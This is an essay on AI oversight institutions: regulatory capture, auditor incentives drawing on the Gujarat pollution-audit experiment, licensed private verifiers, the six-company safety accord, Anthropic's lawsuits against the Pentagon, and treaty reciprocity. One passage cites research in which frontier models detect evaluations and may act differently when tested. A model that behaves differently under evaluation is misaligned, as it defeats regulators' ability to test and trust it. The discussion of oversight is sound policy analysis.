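Public monitoring can harm the people it identifies. Rotblat's register of specialists would give a list of names to foreign recruiters and to anyone who wanted to threaten AI researchers. A public monitor can mostly avoid this by recording what organisations do and naming only the senior officials responsible for decisions. Reports about junior staff should go to an investigator first, since a false accusation can harm someone for years.

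Misreading is hard to avoid, and a wrong number can spread faster than its correction. A false report of a 1.5-gigawatt data center in a rival country could make a government think it was losing a race. Epoch AI publishes its formulas and describes its mistakes, which lets other analysts check for errors. Publishing a range as well as a single number would also help, though news reports will often drop the range. Analysts could also ask the data center's owner for comment before publishing an estimate, but a denial would need evidence too.

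The security objection is that an enemy could use satellite images to choose targets. Some officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran had done this with commercial images. In May, Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, and noted that Iran had its own satellite images. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped showing. If so, the restrictions limited what journalists and aid groups could see more than what Iran could see.

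Some delay is still reasonable in a war, because troops move. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought two weeks would solve the targeting problem and saw little justification for an indefinite hold. A delay would do less to protect a data centre, which can't move and whose address is often in a public permit anyway. There is a stronger case for withholding close-up details that would help a saboteur, such as which cables feed which building. An analyst could leave those out and still publish the site's estimated power.

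## Keeping overseers independent of companies and governments

Outside monitoring, such as the photographs of xAI's turbines, achieves much less if the public body that should act on the evidence serves the company it oversees, or a politician who wants a particular result. Regulatory capture occurs when oversight serves the regulated or another powerful party instead of the public. It doesn't require bribes or even bad faith, and it is hard to prove because a captured regulator can publish the same decision as an honest one that happens to agree with industry.

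### Four routes to capture

Companies can use money to influence overseers through lobbyists, election campaigns and friendly research. The revolving door, in which staff move between government and industry, gives officials a reason to please a future employer or leaves them loyal to a past one. A regulator that depends on a company's expertise because it can't run its own tests will tend to adopt the company's tests and its view of which risks matter. Political pressure comes from inside government, for instance when a president wants a friendly company approved or an embarrassing finding delayed.

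| Route | Sign of capture | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A rule changes in a donor's favour with no new evidence | Donations and meetings, matched to successive drafts |
| Staff movement | An official is more lenient than colleagues towards a past or future employer | Job histories and offers, matched to decisions |
| Company expertise | The regulator copies a company's tests and never finds anything the company missed | The source of each test, and the share of results the regulator repeated |
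| Political pressure | A decision changes after a call from a political office, with no technical reason | Logs of contacts, and draft decisions with dates |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A regulator may copy a company's test because it is the best one available. When there are only a dozen reviews a year, two lenient decisions by the same official could easily be chance. The signs are most useful for deciding what an auditor should check first, and the auditor can check it only if the regulator has kept the records.

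### Expert interviews in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early account of industry influence, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts held in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems policymakers discuss, as an important way companies exert influence. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information, such as withholding details of training data, in nine. One interviewee, who had worked in Congress, said companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than anyone else in the room.

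Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the classic theory, in which large companies seek strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

The sample was small and partly drawn from the researchers' contacts, so the counts show what informed people were worried about, not how often each kind of influence worked. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. They call the problem an emergency, but they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. News articles are a poor basis for measuring it because reporters write about influence when it looks scandalous.

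### Lobbying and staffing in 2026

Lobbying spending has risen sharply since those interviews. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the reporting arm of the watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to political groups before the midterms.

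These figures show how much effort the industry puts into lobbying, but not whether it has succeeded. The companies also disagree with one another, and POGO notes that some favour more oversight. Congress has not passed any of its three main proposals on frontier AI. Lobbying may be the reason, but proposals often stall in Congress without it.

The evidence on staff movement is weaker. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave individual cases, such as Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 people who had led AI work in federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers. That is mildly reassuring, but it would also be true of someone who came from industry and went back to it. These officers also mainly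 managed their agencies' own use of AI, so their careers are weak evidence about officials who test companies' models.

The clearest evidence is of political pressure. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, left in July after three months in the post. The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, whose cyber office withheld the records on the federal review framework. In November, an Associated Press story in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)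 said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems, which is plausible when several agencies test the same models. No public evidence shows that anyone changed a test result for political reasons. But if the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a change.

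### When the overseer cannot judge what it sees

More information does not help a regulator if only the company can interpret it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that more expertise may not be enough for the most capable systems, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The paper cites work in which frontier models recognised evaluations with close to 80% accuracy. A regulator could have such a model's weights and training logs and still not know how it would act once released.

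Disclosure also fails when a company writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the result, because no outsider can use what it discloses. Giving the regulator the company's test report would not solve that problem.

The paper presents its patterns as hypotheses, based on one analyst's ratings of six oversight arrangements. The arrangements for the most capable models were also the weakest legally, so the ratings can't separate the effect of model capability from the effect of weak rules. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model without understanding how it works, so a lack of expertise should weaken the power to stop a release less than the power to demand documents. The regulator still needs grounds for such an order, and if it relied on the company to say when a model was dangerous, it would rarely issue one. It therefore needs its own staff and computing power, and it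 should publish how often its tests found something the developer had not reported.

### How companies can capture openness

Rights of access mostly benefit people with the time and money to use them. In *FOIA, Inc.* (2016), the legal scholar Margaret Kwoka examined a year of requests to six US agencies under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Businesses made roughly two-thirds of the requests to the Securities and Exchange Commission and three-quarters of those to the Food and Drug Administration. Some of these businesses existed to collect and resell government records. Congress had passed FOIA largely with journalists in mind, but they made only a small share of the requests.

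None of this is improper, and a company checking on a competitor may uncover something the public should know. But the agency's staff spend most of their time on commercial requests, and reporters have to wait in the same queue. An AI regulator would probably receive even more commercial requests, since each laboratory would want to see what the others had filed. A company could also overwhelm a regulator with technical material. Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned this tactic, though AI systems have since made long documents very easy to produce.

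Kwoka's main remedy is for agencies to publish the records that businesses keep requesting, so that nobody has to ask. An AI regulator should likewise publish records of its meetings with companies, their comments on draft rules, and its review decisions. Consultation favours insiders if only they see the draft, as when three laboratories commented on the federal review framework before anyone else knew its contents.

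### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing auditors' incentives can make them more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

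Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
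- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

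Low prices help explain why the old system failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Competition had driven the price of an audit down to that of a favourable report, and many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows which mattered most. They expect the changes to depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would do little if auditors could still win customers by being known for leniency.

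An engineer can recheck a pollution audit by returning to the chimney ten days later and measuring the same pollutants with the same equipment, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether an AI model is dangerous. Repeat checks would work best on the more mechanical parts of an AI audit, such as whether the company ran the tests it reported and got those scores. If an auditor falsified five of the 50 tests it reported, a second team that repeated ten at random would have about a 69% chance of repeating at least one of the false ones.

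### Giving public-interest groups a seat

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite accepted that regulators and companies often get better results by cooperating than by fighting over every breach. But the closeness that allows cooperation also makes it easier for companies to capture their regulators. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed tripartism, which gives a public-interest group the right to see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the company, and sue under the same law if the regulator won't act.

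A consumer or safety organisation with security clearance could read an AI laboratory's full incident report, attend the meeting about it and go to court if the regulator dropped the case without good reason. The company would then have to win over the organisation as well as the regulator.

Companies can capture these groups too, through donations, jobs or access. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the seat contestable, so that a rival group could expose a captured one and take its place. This helps only if the rivals are independent. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of capturing the regulator and a 20% chance of capturing the group. If those chances are independent, it has a 4% chance of capturing both. If the same donors and the same small pool of experts influence both, the chance could be close to 20%. This is a real concern in AI, as industry's influence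 over academics came up in ten of Wei and colleagues' interviews.

A group could also be too hostile and block sensible agreements to please its supporters. On balance, the proposal seems worth trying, with published funding, fixed terms and at least two groups that don't share major donors. It would be hardest to apply to classified work, because the government would decide who got clearance.

### Rotating inspectors

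The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants and generally limits them to seven years at one site. This gives them time to learn how the plant works and moves them before they become close friends with its managers. However, each departing inspector takes knowledge of the site with them, and some good candidates turn down the job because they don't want to keep moving their families.

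Government evaluators working inside AI companies would need a similar but probably shorter limit. Two or three years might be enough for an evaluator to understand a company. There are so few of these companies that a second posting would often be at a direct competitor, which would help evaluators compare standards but make companies worry about their secrets leaking.

Rotating auditors does little if the company picks the replacement. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years when 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The nuclear commission decides where its inspectors go next, which is probably at least as important as how long they stay.

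Rotating inspectors also doesn't protect their superiors' decisions from company influence. In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio by December 31 so that engineers could look for cracks. The commission instead let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense, though the chairman disputed this.

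### The case for and against licensed private verifiers

Several American proposals would give much of the work of checking AI developers to independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies licensed by the government. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets", and to Dean Ball, who compares it to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom has turned Ball's version into model legislation.

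Under these proposals, the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses several verifiers, which compete to certify developers. Supporters argue that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the laboratories do, and that any rule legislators write will soon be out of date. Verifiers would be closer to the technology and could revise their tests as it changed. Competition would push them to improve their methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any verifier that did poor work.

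Supporters also argue that with several verifiers, no single office would be as valuable a target for capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator would attract pressure from every industry that AI threatens, including education, health care, finance, law and the media. These industries might want to block useful products even if they were safe.

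Critics object that the developer would usually choose the verifier and pay it. A verifier that failed a major developer could lose one of its few possible customers, and the others would notice. Competition would then reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat. Developers would have even more reason to seek a lenient verifier if its certificate also protected them in court.

AI Frontiers would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, so it would have a stronger reason to investigate than a verifier, which risks mainly its reputation. But the worst AI accidents could cost more than any insurer can pay, and an insurer loses nothing further once it is bankrupt. Insurers also have little data on such accidents, and they would probably keep their assessments confidential, so the public might learn only that a policy existed.

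The critics are right about who should choose and pay verifiers, but this is a flaw in the current bills more than in private verification. Lawmakers could keep the licensed verifiers and assign them as Duflo and colleagues did. They may soon have to decide, because the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. California's SB 813, which would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, failed this year. Connecticut has gone furthest. Its pilot can approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

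### The auditors six companies agreed to hire

Private auditing is about to start without any of these laws. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3.

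By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls on its models. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

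Having outside auditors at six large developers would still be an improvement. But each company would hire its own auditor. That arrangement failed in Gujarat, even though Gujarat had legal penalties that this plan lacks. The reported commitments don't include publishing the audits or having anyone repeat the auditors' work. The auditors may also start before the companies have minimum standards to audit against.

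The companies could fix much of this themselves. They could pay into a common fund, agree on a pool of qualified auditors who do no other business with any of the six, and assign them by lottery for terms of two or three years. A second auditor would repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests, and each company would publish a summary. The pool might contain only four or five firms at first, so some would have conflicts of interest, and every company would worry about an auditor who had just worked for a rival. Confidentiality rules can manage that concern, as they do in financial auditing.

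The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it did, the government would be the natural choice to run the fund and the lottery. Auditors would then depend less on companies and more on officials.

### Who audits the licensing government

A government that licenses verifiers can pressure them. It could refuse a licence to a critic, or hint that a verifier should be lenient with a company that supplies the military and strict with one that has annoyed the president. The Pentagon's unlawful designation of Anthropic suggests that the second risk is plausible. Officials would rarely need to give an order, because a verifier that can't work without a licence will try to guess what they want.

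Licensing rules can give verifiers some protection. Officials would publish the criteria for a licence and explain every decision to grant, refuse or withdraw one. A licence would last for a fixed term. Officials could end it early only for stated faults, and the verifier could appeal to a court. Verifiers would log every contact from officials as well as companies. If several states issued licences and recognised one another's, a verifier that lost favour with one government could still work under another's licence.

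Somebody also has to check whether the licensing office follows these rules. Inspectors general know their agencies well, and the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission criticised it over Davis-Besse. But the president can remove most of them, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office is a safer choice because it works for Congress. It has already found errors in agencies' lists of their own AI systems, and it could compare a random sample of licensing decisions with the published criteria. It can't force an agency to change a decision, though, and a Congress controlled by the president's party may not push for the change.

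A public-interest group with Ayres and Braithwaite's three rights could take the same evidence to court without waiting for Congress. It would need access to the licensing files, including the contact logs, and the legal right to sue the licensing office as well as the companies.

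## Enforcing disclosure duties against governments

A public-interest group could win a lawsuit against a licensing office and still struggle to make the office comply. Governments can sanction companies quickly and heavily, but companies and citizens have few ways to sanction a government that keeps its rules or records secret. This gap in enforcement is widest between states, because no court can force a powerful government to open its files to another.

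### What a breach costs companies, agencies and states

Under the EU AI Act, a company that uses a banned AI practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while an EU institution that does the same risks at most €1.5 million. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its own public bodies. Larger fines might not help much, since taxpayers would pay them rather than the officials responsible.

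US states can fine developers that break their frontier AI laws, and in June the Commerce Department took two models off the market in an afternoon. Someone who wins a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) case against a federal agency gets an order to release the records and sometimes legal fees, which come out of the agency's own budget but are usually small. If an official defies the order, a judge can hold them in contempt. A judge's findings can also trigger a disciplinary inquiry into officials who withheld records arbitrarily, though this almost never happens.

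Powerful states risk even less. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

| Who breaks the duty | Likely sanction | Time it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company | Fines, or an order to withdraw a product | Hours to months | Officials may use the power against critics |
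| A government agency | A court order to release records or cancel a decision | Months to years | Somebody has to sue, and judges often defer on security |
| A powerful state | Protests, or other states withholding their own information | Unpredictable | Nobody can enforce a judgment |

Remedies against a government work better when they let it use a power it wants only if it makes the required disclosures. Officials then have their own reason to publish, and nobody has to collect a fine.

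### Rules that officials cannot use until they publish them

American law already provides a remedy when federal agencies fail to publish their rules. Section 552(a)(1) of FOIA requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies in the Federal Register, along with their formal and informal procedures. If an agency fails to publish any of these, it can't require people to follow it or use it against them, unless they had "actual and timely notice" of its terms.

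In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled against the Bureau of Indian Affairs partly because the bureau had denied a benefit under a rule it had never published. Ramon Ruiz, who lived 15 miles from his tribe's reservation in Arizona, had applied for federal assistance after a strike closed the copper mine where he worked. The bureau refused because an internal manual limited the assistance to people living on reservations.

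The same argument could help an AI company that officials left out of the briefings on the federal review framework. If officials refused to clear the company as a trusted partner because it had missed a deadline that appears only in the unpublished text, it could argue that the government can't use that deadline against it. The June order disclaims any new enforceable rights, but an executive order can't repeal a right that Congress created by statute.

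The remedy has serious gaps, though. The three companies that commented on a draft of the framework would struggle to claim that they had no notice of the parts kept in the final version. The government could defeat other companies' claims by showing each of them the text in private, without informing the public. FOIA's exemptions also apply to the duty to publish, so the remedy would be unavailable if a court accepted that the whole framework is properly classified.

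Because the review is voluntary, a company that stays out breaks no rule, and the government has nothing to enforce against it. If officials later restrict the company's model, they can cite export law, which is public. The company would then have to prove that the real reason was its refusal to take part.

Congress could close most of these gaps with a short amendment that bars the government from refusing any benefit, including early access to a model, because of an unpublished condition. The amendment would also end the use of private notice to a company as a substitute for publication. Officials could still withhold test questions and thresholds, because a company doesn't need those to know what it has to do.

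### Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon

Courts can also cancel a government decision, as they did in part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, on terms that forbade using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses", and the company refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

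He relied on two laws. Challenges under one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one there and one in a trial court in California, and got opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin, who sits on the federal trial court for northern California, decided the case there on August 27. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that the government punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and gave the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo that officials wrote after Trump and Hegseth's announcements. Its main claim was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic has no access to Claude once the Pentagon has installed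 it. A Pentagon official repeated the claim in a court declaration on March 17 and dropped it in a second declaration a week later.

Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only through the lawsuit. If officials had shown the company the memo first, it could have pointed out the error before the designation took effect. The lawsuit also showed how officials had reached the decision. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, was negotiating a contract with Anthropic at the same time. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, he told the company that they were "very close" to a deal. FedScoop reports that after the government added emails and other documents to the record, Lin said it had "gotten worse for the government".

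The appeals panel ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing authorised functions, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority called for "more deference" on national security and held that the company's motive was irrelevant, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but its article quotes the opinion at some length.

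Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant FASCSA to address hostile and deceptive acts. She argued that the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

| | Trial court in California, August 27 | Appeals panel in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | A designation under section 3252 of the defence procurement code, and the public orders of February 27 | A designation under FASCSA |
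| Whose acts create a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law concerns covert, hostile acts | No, only what the company does |
| Immediate action without a prior hearing | Unlawful, because the government showed no urgency | Lawful on national security grounds |
| Result | Designation cancelled, with a permanent injunction | Designation stands |

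The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement, since it is easier to treat an American supplier as "any person" than as an adversary. The Californian case was also broader, because Lin had to rule on Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded had no statutory basis, and on a ban that covered agencies with no role in national security.

### What the rulings say about deference

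Both courts accepted that they owed the government deference on security. Lin mostly examined things a judge can check without military expertise, such as when officials wrote their reasons, whether Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and whether the right official had assessed the risk. The panel gave most weight to a prediction about what Anthropic might do to future models. Judges are poorly placed to reject such a prediction, especially about AI. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

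The Pentagon has a reasonable case for wide discretion over its own suppliers. A military can't easily depend on a product whose maker may refuse to support some lawful operations, and a judge who wrongly forced it to keep that product could endanger lives. But the Pentagon could have changed suppliers without calling Anthropic a security risk, and Anthropic had offered to help with the change. Lin's injunction of March 26 (2026) had already left the Pentagon free to switch.

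This suggests that legislators should write disclosure duties as steps a judge can verify. A court can easily tell whether an agency published its criteria within 14 days, but will find it much harder to overrule an official who says publication would harm national security. Exceptions for urgency need the same care, because an agency can otherwise use them to skip every other step. An official who invokes urgency should have to write down the reason the same day, and the exception should expire within weeks.

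Both rulings could still change. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban.

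Anthropic's experience also shows how late a court can rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by September 2. The appeals panel expedited the case but still ruled 23 days after that date. In April it had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the panel's reasoning that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while suspending the designation would have meant judges managing military technology during a war.

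### Powers that depend on a report to Congress

Section 3252 requires the secretary, before designating a supplier, to tell certain committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that discussed no such measures. The government called this a harmless error and pointed out that Congress had not asked for more information. Lin disagreed, because nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper report. The omission was one of the grounds for finding the designation unlawful.

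If the government fails to submit a report required by section 3252, there is no consequence unless someone sues. Congress could instead make a power lapse automatically when a report is missing. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress in the preceding 90 days. But renewal can become a formality. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979, usually with a short, repetitive notice. A similar rule for AI should specify what the report has to contain, such as the number of models reviewed, the length of each review and every refusal. An auditor outside the executive branch would confirm that the report was complete before the power continued.

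Congress can also attach conditions to money. The defence authorisation act for 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave lawmakers, among other things, unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. This puts pressure on the officials who control the records, which a fine on the whole department would not do. It works best on spending that leaders value and the public can do without. Cutting the budget for testing AI models, for example, would punish the wrong people. It also depends on Congress passing the condition.

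*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes broader limits. It accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, and that the June export controls may have been legitimate. But it would subject any restriction to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, whatever legal power the government used. If the limits depended on which legal power was used, officials could avoid them by switching from an AI law to export law, or to a voluntary request.

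A congressional override is a limited check on executive restrictions. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. Both chambers must pass a measure and send it to the president, who can veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president with the support of 34 senators could keep a restriction in place indefinitely.

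Making restrictions expire by default would solve this. For example, a restriction could end after 60 days unless both chambers voted to extend it. A justified restriction might then expire because of delay or party conflict in Congress, so the law should guarantee a prompt vote. Even with that risk, automatic expiry seems safer for a power that officials can use against a single company.

### The case for acting quickly

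The main argument against these conditions is that they all take time. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support requiring government approval before developers release dangerous models. They think Congress would have to authorise this by law, and warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for the pace of AI. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator that has to give 30 days' notice will act too late, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. On this view, an AI regulator needs an exemption from much of procedural law.

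The argument is strong for the first few days of an emergency but weak after that. American law already lets agencies issue a rule without public comment when they have good cause. Lin also accepted in her ruling that the government may sometimes act first and hear objections later, for instance when a suspected terrorist group could move its money if warned. She objected that the Pentagon had not shown any such urgency.

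A regulator could therefore stop a release within an hour and still explain why soon afterwards. It might publish the order and its legal basis within two days, and a redacted statement of reasons within two weeks. The order would expire after 30 days unless the regulator renewed it with a full report to Congress, and the company could go to court at any point. Lin granted Anthropic its first injunction 17 days after the company sued, so some courts can act this quickly.

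Prompt disclosure is risky when the reason for an order is a weakness that attackers could still exploit. The regulator could show that part of its reasons to a judge and a cleared reviewer, and publish it once the developer has fixed the weakness. A later review also can't restore the customers a company lost during a mistaken order, which is a reason to keep the first period short.

### Reciprocity between states

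An AI treaty can't rely on these domestic remedies if a powerful state refuses to obey a court. It can instead rely on reciprocity, where one state can stop sharing information if the other hides its AI work.

Whether this deters hiding depends on four quantities. Suppose a state gains *g* in each period that it hides a project, and the other state detects the project with probability *p* in each period. Once the other state detects it, that state stops sharing information forever, and the hiding state loses the benefits of mutual openness, which are worth *c* to it per period. The hiding state values a benefit in the next period at a fraction *d* of the same benefit today.

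Losing *c* in every future period costs the state *d* × *c* / (1 − *d*) in today's terms, because *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on adds up to *d* / (1 − *d*). It suffers that loss with probability *p*. Hiding therefore does not pay if:

*g* ≤ *d* × *p* × *c* / (1 − *d*)

The condition is the same whether the state hides for one period or until the other side catches it, provided that the gain stops once it is caught.

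| Value of the future (*d*) | Chance of detection (*p*) | Value of openness (*c*) | Largest gain that retaliation deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | Any | 0 | 0 |

Better detection helps a lot, but only when a state values openness. Even if detection were certain, a state with a *d* of 0.9 would hide any project worth more than nine times as much to it as openness.

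A closed state may well place little value on mutual openness. It can already learn a good deal about American data centres from permits, company reports and satellite images, and would keep those sources if a treaty collapsed. An open state has fewer alternatives to a treaty because it can't read the closed state's permits. The threat to end mutual openness is therefore weakest against the state that the other side most wants to inspect. Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 fits this pattern, since Moscow gave up American data to pursue unrelated aims.

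AI could also lower *d*. Leaders who expected the race for advanced AI to end within a few years would care less about losing information a decade later. Reducing *d* from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the deterrent by a factor of nine, as much as reducing the chance of detection from 20% to about 2%.

Permanent retaliation is also too severe in practice. If innocent activity set off a false alarm in 5% of periods, the agreement would have a 64% chance of collapsing within 20 periods even if nobody cheated. States could instead suspend sharing for three periods, but the largest gain from cheating they could deter would fall from 1.8 to about 0.49. A short suspension that becomes permanent after repeated violations would probably be a better compromise.

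If a state cares little about openness, negotiators have to add something else that it would lose if caught breaking the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bars its members from trading certain chemicals with states outside it. Members of an AI agreement could similarly sell advanced chips only to states that admit inspectors. Suppose a state with a *d* of 0.9 cared nothing for openness but valued this trade at 0.5 per period. With a 20% chance of detection, the threat of losing the trade would deter violations that gain the state up to 0.9.

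Trade gives the most leverage over states that can't make their own chips. It gives much less over the United States, which would be the seller, and over China to the extent that China can supply itself. Selling chips to a rival would also increase the computing power it could later hide. For the most powerful states, an agreement would probably also have to reduce the gain from hiding, for instance by limiting the size of data centres so that a secret project could achieve less before inspectors found it.
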